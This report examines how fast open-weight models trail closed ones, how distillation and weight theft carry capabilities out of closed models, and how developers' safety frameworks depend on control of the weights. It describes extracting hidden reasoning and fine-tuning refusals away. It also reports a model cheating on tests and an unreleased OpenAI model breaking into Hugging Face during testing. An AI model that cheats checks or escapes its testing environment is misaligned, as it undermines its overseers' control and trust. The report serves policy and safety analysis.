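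In the same fit, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. Open models therefore gain as much in one month as closed models gain in 1.41 months (5.5 ÷ 3.9), so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months every month. A lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, when Mozilla published the figures, would disappear in just under 11 months. Open models would catch up in July 2027 and then move ahead.

This date is unreliable, because a small error in either doubling time moves it a long way. If open models' doubling time were 4.7 months instead of 3.9, they would need 26 months to catch up. Estimates of doubling times often change by more than that. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,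 safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

Other measurements of the lag don't show it shrinking this fast either. Epoch AI put the general lag at three months in October 2025. At Mozilla's rates it should have almost vanished by May 2026, but Epoch found it had grown to four months. AISI's December test suggests that the lag in hacking had stayed about the same since July, whereas at Mozilla's rates it would have shrunk by two months. These results make a forecast based on Mozilla's fit less credible, though they don't refute the fit itself, because the indexes measure different things.

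Catching up is also easier than overtaking. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, open-weight developers close the gap by reproducing advances that others have already made. After catching up, they would have to make the next advance themselves, and we can't infer how quickly they could do that from their progress while catching up.

### Reasons the real lead may be longer

A defender of the second premise can object that test scores overstate how capable open-weight models are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in tests by the company Irregular.

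These are good reasons to distrust developers' own scores and public tests, but they apply less to AISI's figures. AISI is an independent tester, and it thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open-weight models. GLM-5.3 can also attack real software. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

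Comparisons of raw ability can understate what an open-weight model offers a criminal. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards for its ability tests, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal may well prefer a slightly worse model that rarely refuses over a slightly better one that blocks many requests.

Results on long, difficult tasks are better evidence for a longer lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine through 41 known flaws. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, a test built around a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A half-completed attack is of little use to a criminal who needs a finished one,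 though Kimi K3 did complete the attack in one run out of ten.

This gap soon narrowed. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 ten times on each of the same 41 flaws. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. CAISI uses its own version of the test, so the two sets of counts can't be combined, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the same kind of task that Kimi K3 had failed. Open-weight models can score zero on hard tasks for months and then nearly catch up with a single release.

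Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The public lag is four months, but the company had sole control of the ability for seven months. Open-weight developers also delay publication, but the known delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights are about two weeks or less.

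This objection is correct, so published figures understate how long a developer is the only one with an ability. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much. A government or software maker can't plan around extra months it doesn't know about, and may not learn that an ability exists until the model is announced.

### What a lead of some months is worth

The second premise can stop being true of a model, as it did for Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it was the only model that could build sophisticated attacks unaided, but in late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic still fully controlled Mythos Preview's weights, but withdrawing the model would no longer have taken the ability away from attackers.

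A plan that relies on exclusive access to an ability therefore needs an end date. It can work if the lead lasts long enough for defenders to repair the most dangerous flaws, but not if the plan requires that attackers never get the ability. Leading developers will usually have some ability that nobody else has, but it will be a different one each year.

The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. The lag in hacking was about the same in December 2026 as in July, but the best open-weight model could do far more in December because the closed models it followed had improved so much. If closed models make another jump like the one in April 2026 and the lag is five months, anyone with suitable hardware can have the new ability five months later.

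Hardware delays some users for longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. People who can rent larger machines avoid this delay, and they may pay less than the first users of the closed model did. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

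## How capabilities leave a closed model

A rival can reproduce some of a closed model's capabilities by training its own model on the answers the company sells. Thinking Machines Lab openly used this technique, called distillation, on Kimi K2.5 when it built Inkling, and it also works on models whose weights never leave the company's servers. The weights can also get out through theft or an insider's carelessness. The second premise, that a held model's capabilities are not available elsewhere, can therefore fail even if no competitor develops them independently.

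### How distillation works

Researchers call the model in training the "student" and the one that supplies the answers the "teacher". The student's developer collects prompts on the subjects it cares about, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For programming tasks, the developer can find many of the bad answers automatically by running the code.

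During fine-tuning, the student works through each of the teacher's answers one token at a time. At every step it gives a probability to each token that could come next, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make the teacher's actual choice more probable. For one prompt and its answer, the algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

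Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability that a student with weights θ assigns to that token. A token adds 2.3 to the total if the student assigns it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by people uses the same formula.

A developer who holds the teacher's weights can train a student on more information than a customer can. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03. A customer sees only the word "Canberra", but the developer can train the student to match all the probabilities, which also show which wrong answers are more likely. Outsiders usually have to compensate by collecting more answers.

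The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer. Companies usually show customers only a summary. In Anthropic's own tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. 许 reported the figures in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

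Reasoning is useful for many tasks, so a student model trained on another model's answers can improve at subjects the prompts didn't cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes company research in which distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training answers contained little about either. A developer that blocks answers about weapons therefore makes such abilities harder to copy, but not impossible.

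Distillation copies a capability less well if the student's developer never asked the teacher about it or the teacher refused to answer. The result also depends on how many answers the developer can collect and how much computing power it has, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign copies can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that the copies can seem comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. GLM-5.2's results on public and unpublished tests fit this pattern, though distillation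 isn't the only possible cause.

Most of the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. The student gets none of the safeguards that the operator runs around the teacher, and it can learn the teacher's refusals only if its training data contains them. Someone who wants a good programming model asks the teacher about programming, gets few refusals and has no reason to keep those few in the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training.

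Distillation does not automatically give the student model safeguards, but the student's developer can add them. Inkling, for example, did better on a safety test than Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers. An unsafe student is therefore partly the result of its developer's choices.

### With and without permission

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum classes this as authorised distillation, along with distilling an open model whose licence permits it. In what the Forum calls adversarial distillation, the student model's developer usually works covertly, sees only the teacher model's outputs and often breaks the terms of use.

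Unauthorised distillation is hard to recognise because it uses the same training as authorised distillation. A researcher may have good reasons to ask a model to explain its reasoning or to grade another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request would seem harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of a prompt like this arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

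### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

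In the 23 April memorandum by Kratsios quoted above, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum named no companies and had little immediate force. The Next Web describes it as a policy statement that tells federal departments to share intelligence with developers, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

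Anthropic's accusations grew over the summer. According to Lawfare, the company told American lawmakers in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
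| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company was most active. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, probably to collect such records.

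Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers and keeping some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests. Some contained confidential material, including surveillance footage and working passwords. People who run Kimi's weights on their own machines avoid this risk, but customers of Moonshot's service had no way of knowing about it.

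On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing StepFun and five companies that were also on Anthropic's list. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies described campaigns since at least late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Outsiders can't check the logs behind these claims. Several American companies and three agencies reached similar conclusions, but the agencies' findings may not be separate confirmation, because they may have relied partly on the companies' records.

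None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind American companies. Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation three months later.

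China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the Ministry of Commerce's response to the September advisory. A spokesperson said that the claims were groundless, that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that China would retaliate against any measures taken on this pretext. The American companies agree that distillation is common and legitimate in itself. They object to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address.

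### How much of Chinese progress it explains

According to CyberScoop, the American agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. If so, better protection of closed models would slow open-weight ones considerably. If it is only a supplement, open-weight models' lag would remain a matter of months even if closed models were perfectly protected.

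The published counts don't show which of these views is right because, as EconoTimes notes, neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who regards distillation as theft, as calling it "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress.

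A rough calculation suggests that Moonshot didn't get Kimi K2.5's general knowledge from distillation. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15 trillion on which Moonshot trained the model. But a small amount of good post-training data can change a model a great deal, so distillation may account for far more than 0.1% of its ability.

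The history of Mythos Preview also suggests that Chinese developers did much of the work themselves or learned from several sources. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public and has seen no attempts to distil it, yet by September GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at attacking browsers. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote hacking challenges based on public data and had another American company's best model solve them, with Claude Opus 4.6 grading the answers. Distillation may have helped, but not from Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability.

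*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance isn't among the companies that Anthropic or the agencies accused. Its example suggests that a Chinese company can develop models without distilling those of its rivals, but also that ByteDance's managers expected the ban to slow them down.

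Anthropic says the rapid advances of the companies it accuses depend "in significant part" on American models. It uses this claim to defend its long-standing support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Critics cite Chinese progress as evidence that the restrictions have failed, and Anthropic replies that much of that progress was copied. This conclusion suits Anthropic's business and policy interests, but it could still be true. The public evidence shows at most that copying explains part of the progress. Better evidence may come in 2027, when Chinese developers release models trained after American companies strengthened their defences. If distillation is as important as the agencies claim, those models should be further behind American ones.

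### Whether developers can stop it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, runs classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and bans accounts. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in its own tests, where attempts to extract hidden reasoning worked 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

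These figures measure how much reasoning outsiders obtain, not how good a student they can train with it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a defence too early, immediately after distillation. A real developer would then train the student with reinforcement learning, and when they added this step, some defences that had seemed effective failed. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. In OpenAI's experiments, however, students trained on exact reasoning still did better than students trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning might close that gap, so the 8.6-point difference between Anthropic's two students may overstate how much protection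 summaries give.

Distillers can also switch to a different model. Z.ai first tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to models whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. A company that protects its model well may just send distillers to a competitor. Purchased conversations are another difficulty, since the buyer never contacts the model's developer. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers them harder to stop than direct campaigns.

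Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. O'Shei objects that these customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a faulty process run longer. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, and some developers had to change their software. The company also said publicly that it had given up meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for what they use. A competitor short of money could decide to keep distillers as customers.

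### Losing the weights themselves

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. Stealing weights is a more ordinary crime, in which someone has to get a file out of a guarded system.

The best-known leak of a language model's weights involved no hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models of up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the file was already spreading directly between users' computers, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. In March, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned that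 model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for under $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. Anyone with the leaked file could do the same, adding skills distilled from OpenAI's model to weights that Meta hadn't meant them to have.

LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and Meta published its successor openly that July. A leak of a leading closed model would matter more. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

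| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
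| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes protection against the attackers in the rows above it. Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would take years of work, as well as help from governments' security agencies.

In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter security, designed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders from stealing the weights. It said the measures weren't meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company with sophisticated attacks. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, two levels below what the most valuable models might need. Outsiders can't easily judge how far Anthropic or its competitors have advanced since then, because describing their defences in detail would help thieves.

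Among other measures in 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. A leading model's weights are a far larger file than an answer to a customer, so a limit can slow theft of the weights while still letting answers through. If a thief could send out only one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit does not prevent distillation, which uses only the model's text output, in amounts that the company's servers are meant to send.

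| | Distillation | Theft or leak of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What others gain | An approximate copy of some abilities | The exact model, with all its abilities |
| What they still need | A model to train, many answers and computing power | Machines to run the model |
| Which safeguards come along | Few, unless the new developer adds its own | Trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove |
| Whether the developer notices | Often, from patterns in the traffic; less often if others resell the answers | Immediately if someone publishes the file; perhaps never if a careful thief keeps it |
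| Whether the developer can undo it | It can close accounts but can't recover the answers or delete the student | It can ask websites to remove copies but can't recall them all |

Theft of a model's weights is worse for the developer in nearly every respect, but distillation appears far more often in the public record. Distillation is also gradual, so a company that discovers a campaign halfway through can keep the distiller from getting the rest, whereas a thief who has copied all the weights needs nothing more.

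Distillation and weight theft also threaten different models. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a company can prevent it by limiting access to its own staff or, less reliably, to a small group of trusted users. Thieves can still try to steal an unreleased model's weights from the company's servers, and they have the most reason to target the strongest models.

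## How security frameworks depend on control of the weights

Developers guard their weights partly because most of their other protections would stop working if the weights got out. A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities trigger which protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one, and most of the protections in all three work only while the developer, or a host it trusts, runs the model. Some frameworks and laws also tie the protections a closed model needs to what people can already download, so a company that releases the weights of a strong model can reduce the protections its competitors have to apply.

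### Protections that stop working on a published model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs dangerous abilities with protections. For example, if a model can significantly help someone with, say, a science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to run classifiers that block dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users from the classifiers, keep searching for new jailbreaks and secure the weights.

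Anthropic (2026) also publishes its October 2024 design for these protections, which has four layers. First, the company decides how strict to be with each group of users. Second, classifiers check requests and answers as they pass. Third, slower programs review the answers afterward. For example, a cheap model scans them and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. Fourth, if somebody still finds a jailbreak, staff retrain the classifiers or, as a stopgap, change the instructions the model receives.

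OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets out three arguments staff can make that malicious users won't cause such harm with a model. They can argue that the model will refuse to help and withstand jailbreaks, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, only the first argument is left, and it fails as soon as somebody fine-tunes the refusals away.

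Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, relies on similar measures, including user verification, account moderation, monitoring and jailbreak patching. The table compares Anthropic's protections with those OpenAI gives as examples.

| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Does it work on a published model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Vets partners who need looser filters | Verifies identities | No |
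| Filters | Classifiers check requests and answers | Blocks unsafe requests and answers | No |
| Monitoring | Slower classifiers re-examine answers | Looks for suspicious patterns of use | No |
| Account bans | Acts on breaches of its usage policy | Blocks people and organisations, sometimes for good | No |
| Repair after release | Retrains classifiers or changes instructions | Patches known jailbreaks | No |
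| Security of the weights | Gives staff temporary access, with colleagues' approval | Encrypts the weights and logs access | No |
| Refusals | Restricts what the model will do | Trains the model to refuse | Yes, until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Reports the results every three to six months | Tests models before deployment | Yes, if done before release |

Rolling back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, counts as a repair. Companies that host an open-weight model can apply some of these protections, but the protections affect only people who choose to use their service.

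Publishing a model's weights removes the main defence against some harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, suggests that monitoring after release may work better than tests before release against harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to interfere in elections. A developer that published its weights would lose that monitoring and have to rely on the tests.

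Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations on chemical and biological weapons also call for every leading developer to show that using its products or stealing its weights wouldn't make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists only those two routes, but people get open-weight models by downloading them legally. A developer could therefore guard against both routes and still give everyone the model.

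OpenAI's framework does cover the release of weights. If the company decides to release the weights of an existing model, it may have to assess the model again, and its testers should then try fine-tuning it to cause harm, as they did with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the evidence that a training run is safe before continuing it, which they could do just as easily if they planned to publish the model.

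Most of OpenAI's recent additions to its safety rules depend on control of the weights, and some are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. They add about 20% to the computing power required. Someone with a downloaded model could set up the same monitoring, but a criminal wouldn't, and many honest users would rather save the money.

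OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Only OpenAI had the model's weights, but it wasn't monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident counts against the third premise of the argument from control to safety, that whoever holds a model can see misuse and stop it. Holding the weights makes monitoring possible, but the company still has to decide that a model needs it.

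By September, OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places it at "Critical", the framework's highest level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists the company's defences as alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment, training the model to behave as intended, would remain in a copy of the model if OpenAI published the weights.

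### What a competitor's release allows

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may relax its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
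- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this.

Two of these three conditions are much weaker when the other developer has published its weights. Almost any filter on a closed model is more protective than safeguards that users can remove, so OpenAI could meet the third condition even after dropping most of its own safeguards. It could meet the first by arguing that criminals can already download the ability. OpenAI would still have to announce the change, and the risk of bad publicity may restrain it more than the other two conditions do.

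The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised more than the version of February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

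Under the current policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. It must then explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', and what it has done to press for regulation. Such a decision needs approval from the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

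Anthropic has also made promises about models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and these depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close to having one but all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety. The second promise would no longer apply if even one open-weight developer had such a model and couldn't make the argument. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to do so.

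OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how far competitors' actions can change their commitments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. Both companies also measure some dangerous abilities against what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. If the baseline were the latest open-weight models, each new release would make the next closed model look less dangerous. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's release can change which protections a model needs but not whether the model counts as dangerous.

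Google DeepMind's framework also notes that one developer's measures against the theft of weights benefit society much less if other developers don't take similar ones.

### Rules tied to what anyone can download

European rules go further than these clauses, because they offer an exemption that companies don't have to justify case by case. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, commit to protecting these models against theft and unauthorised access until they publish the weights or securely delete them. But a model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

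The rationale for the exemption is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, and the company can spend the money it saves on guarding its newest model. The exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

It is harder to say when a model qualifies. The exemption requires the closed model to be inferior to an open one, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 only equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, so GLM-5.2 alone wouldn't have exempted GPT-5.2. OpenAI would have had a much better case for an exemption by November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. But a closed model can be worse than an open one at most things and still better at biology, which a single overall score wouldn't show. The safest reading is that the open model has to be better in every dangerous capability. A stolen model can also be useful in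 ways that its scores don't measure, for example if thieves use it to develop jailbreaks that work on its successors.

The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule issued in January 2025, would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The department exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

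So a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to post them on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Few companies would give away weights that were expensive to train just to avoid applying for a licence, so the exemption probably wouldn't have caused many releases. But the government's control lasted only as long as the company chose to keep the weights private.

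The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It didn't cite the exemption for published weights as a reason.

### How one release can lower several requirements

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model in June that outperforms every closed model from January, including at hacking. Under the European code, the developers of the January models no longer have to protect those models' weights from theft. If the new model also has weak safeguards, OpenAI can consider relaxing its filters on hacking requests. If it can also automate AI research, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety no longer applies.

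These requirements would not return later, because nobody can recall the open model. They would still apply to newer closed models, but only while those models stayed ahead of open ones. If open models trail closed ones by as much as AISI measured in hacking, a new closed model might need full protection for about half a year.

That matters because a downloadable ability isn't equally available to everyone. The strongest open-weight models take expensive hardware and some skill to run. If a company removed the filters from an equally capable closed model, many more people could use the same ability for an attack, since they would need only a browser and a bank card. OpenAI's first condition, that overall risk must not rise, should rule this out if OpenAI applies it strictly.

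OpenAI has so far added protections to its newest models, as it did with Astra. That is weak evidence about the clause, because Astra was well ahead of the open-weight models of the time. A better test will come when OpenAI has to decide how much to spend on protecting an older model that an open-weight model has overtaken.

### A framework for models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models can't use most of the protections in these frameworks, and until recently they had few detailed alternatives. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It is based on a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with changes to the steps that assume a developer still controls its model.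 It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the most advanced available, so it puts no extra burden on small ones.

It has six stages, starting with identifying the risks. Some risks involve deliberate misuse, which the developer can't see. One example is unlabeled AI-generated text or images. Other risks are accidental. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and products built on a popular model can inherit its flaws, as Composer 2 could from Kimi K2.5.

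In the second stage, the developer sets thresholds. The general framework already has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Tse and colleagues keep these but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They weigh four things:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model. A closed model runs on a service with consistent rules, whereas an open one may run in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's spare room.
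- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. The possible culprits include ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. The groups also help each other, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
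- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends on such things as computer security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger is more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula and ask developers to judge the four together, so two careful developers could reach different answers about the same model.

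The third stage is analysis. Before training, a developer should estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with the model's size. Before release, it should attack its own model in the ways outsiders might, including by fine-tuning. After release, it can look for indirect signs of misuse, such as abuse of comparable closed models. Developers of open-weight models would therefore depend partly on their closed competitors for information about how criminals use AI.

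Tse and colleagues also want the checks on an open model to depend on how it compares with the best closed models already available: the most intensive checks if it exceeds them, standard checks if it equals them, and lighter ones if it is well below. The European code does the reverse, setting security requirements for closed models by comparing them with open ones. Together, the two rules could lower requirements step by step. When a company releases a stronger closed model, open-weight developers can publish somewhat stronger models with light checks, and older closed models then become exempt from the code's security requirements. Each decision looks reasonable compared with what already exists, but the total danger keeps rising.

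Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases and want developers to review the trend periodically. The red lines also set a limit that doesn't depend on competitors.

### Green, yellow and red

The fourth stage sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if others strip out the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm.
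- **Yellow:** the developer may release the model only in a restricted or gradual way, for example to vetted researchers or through an API while it considers publishing the weights.
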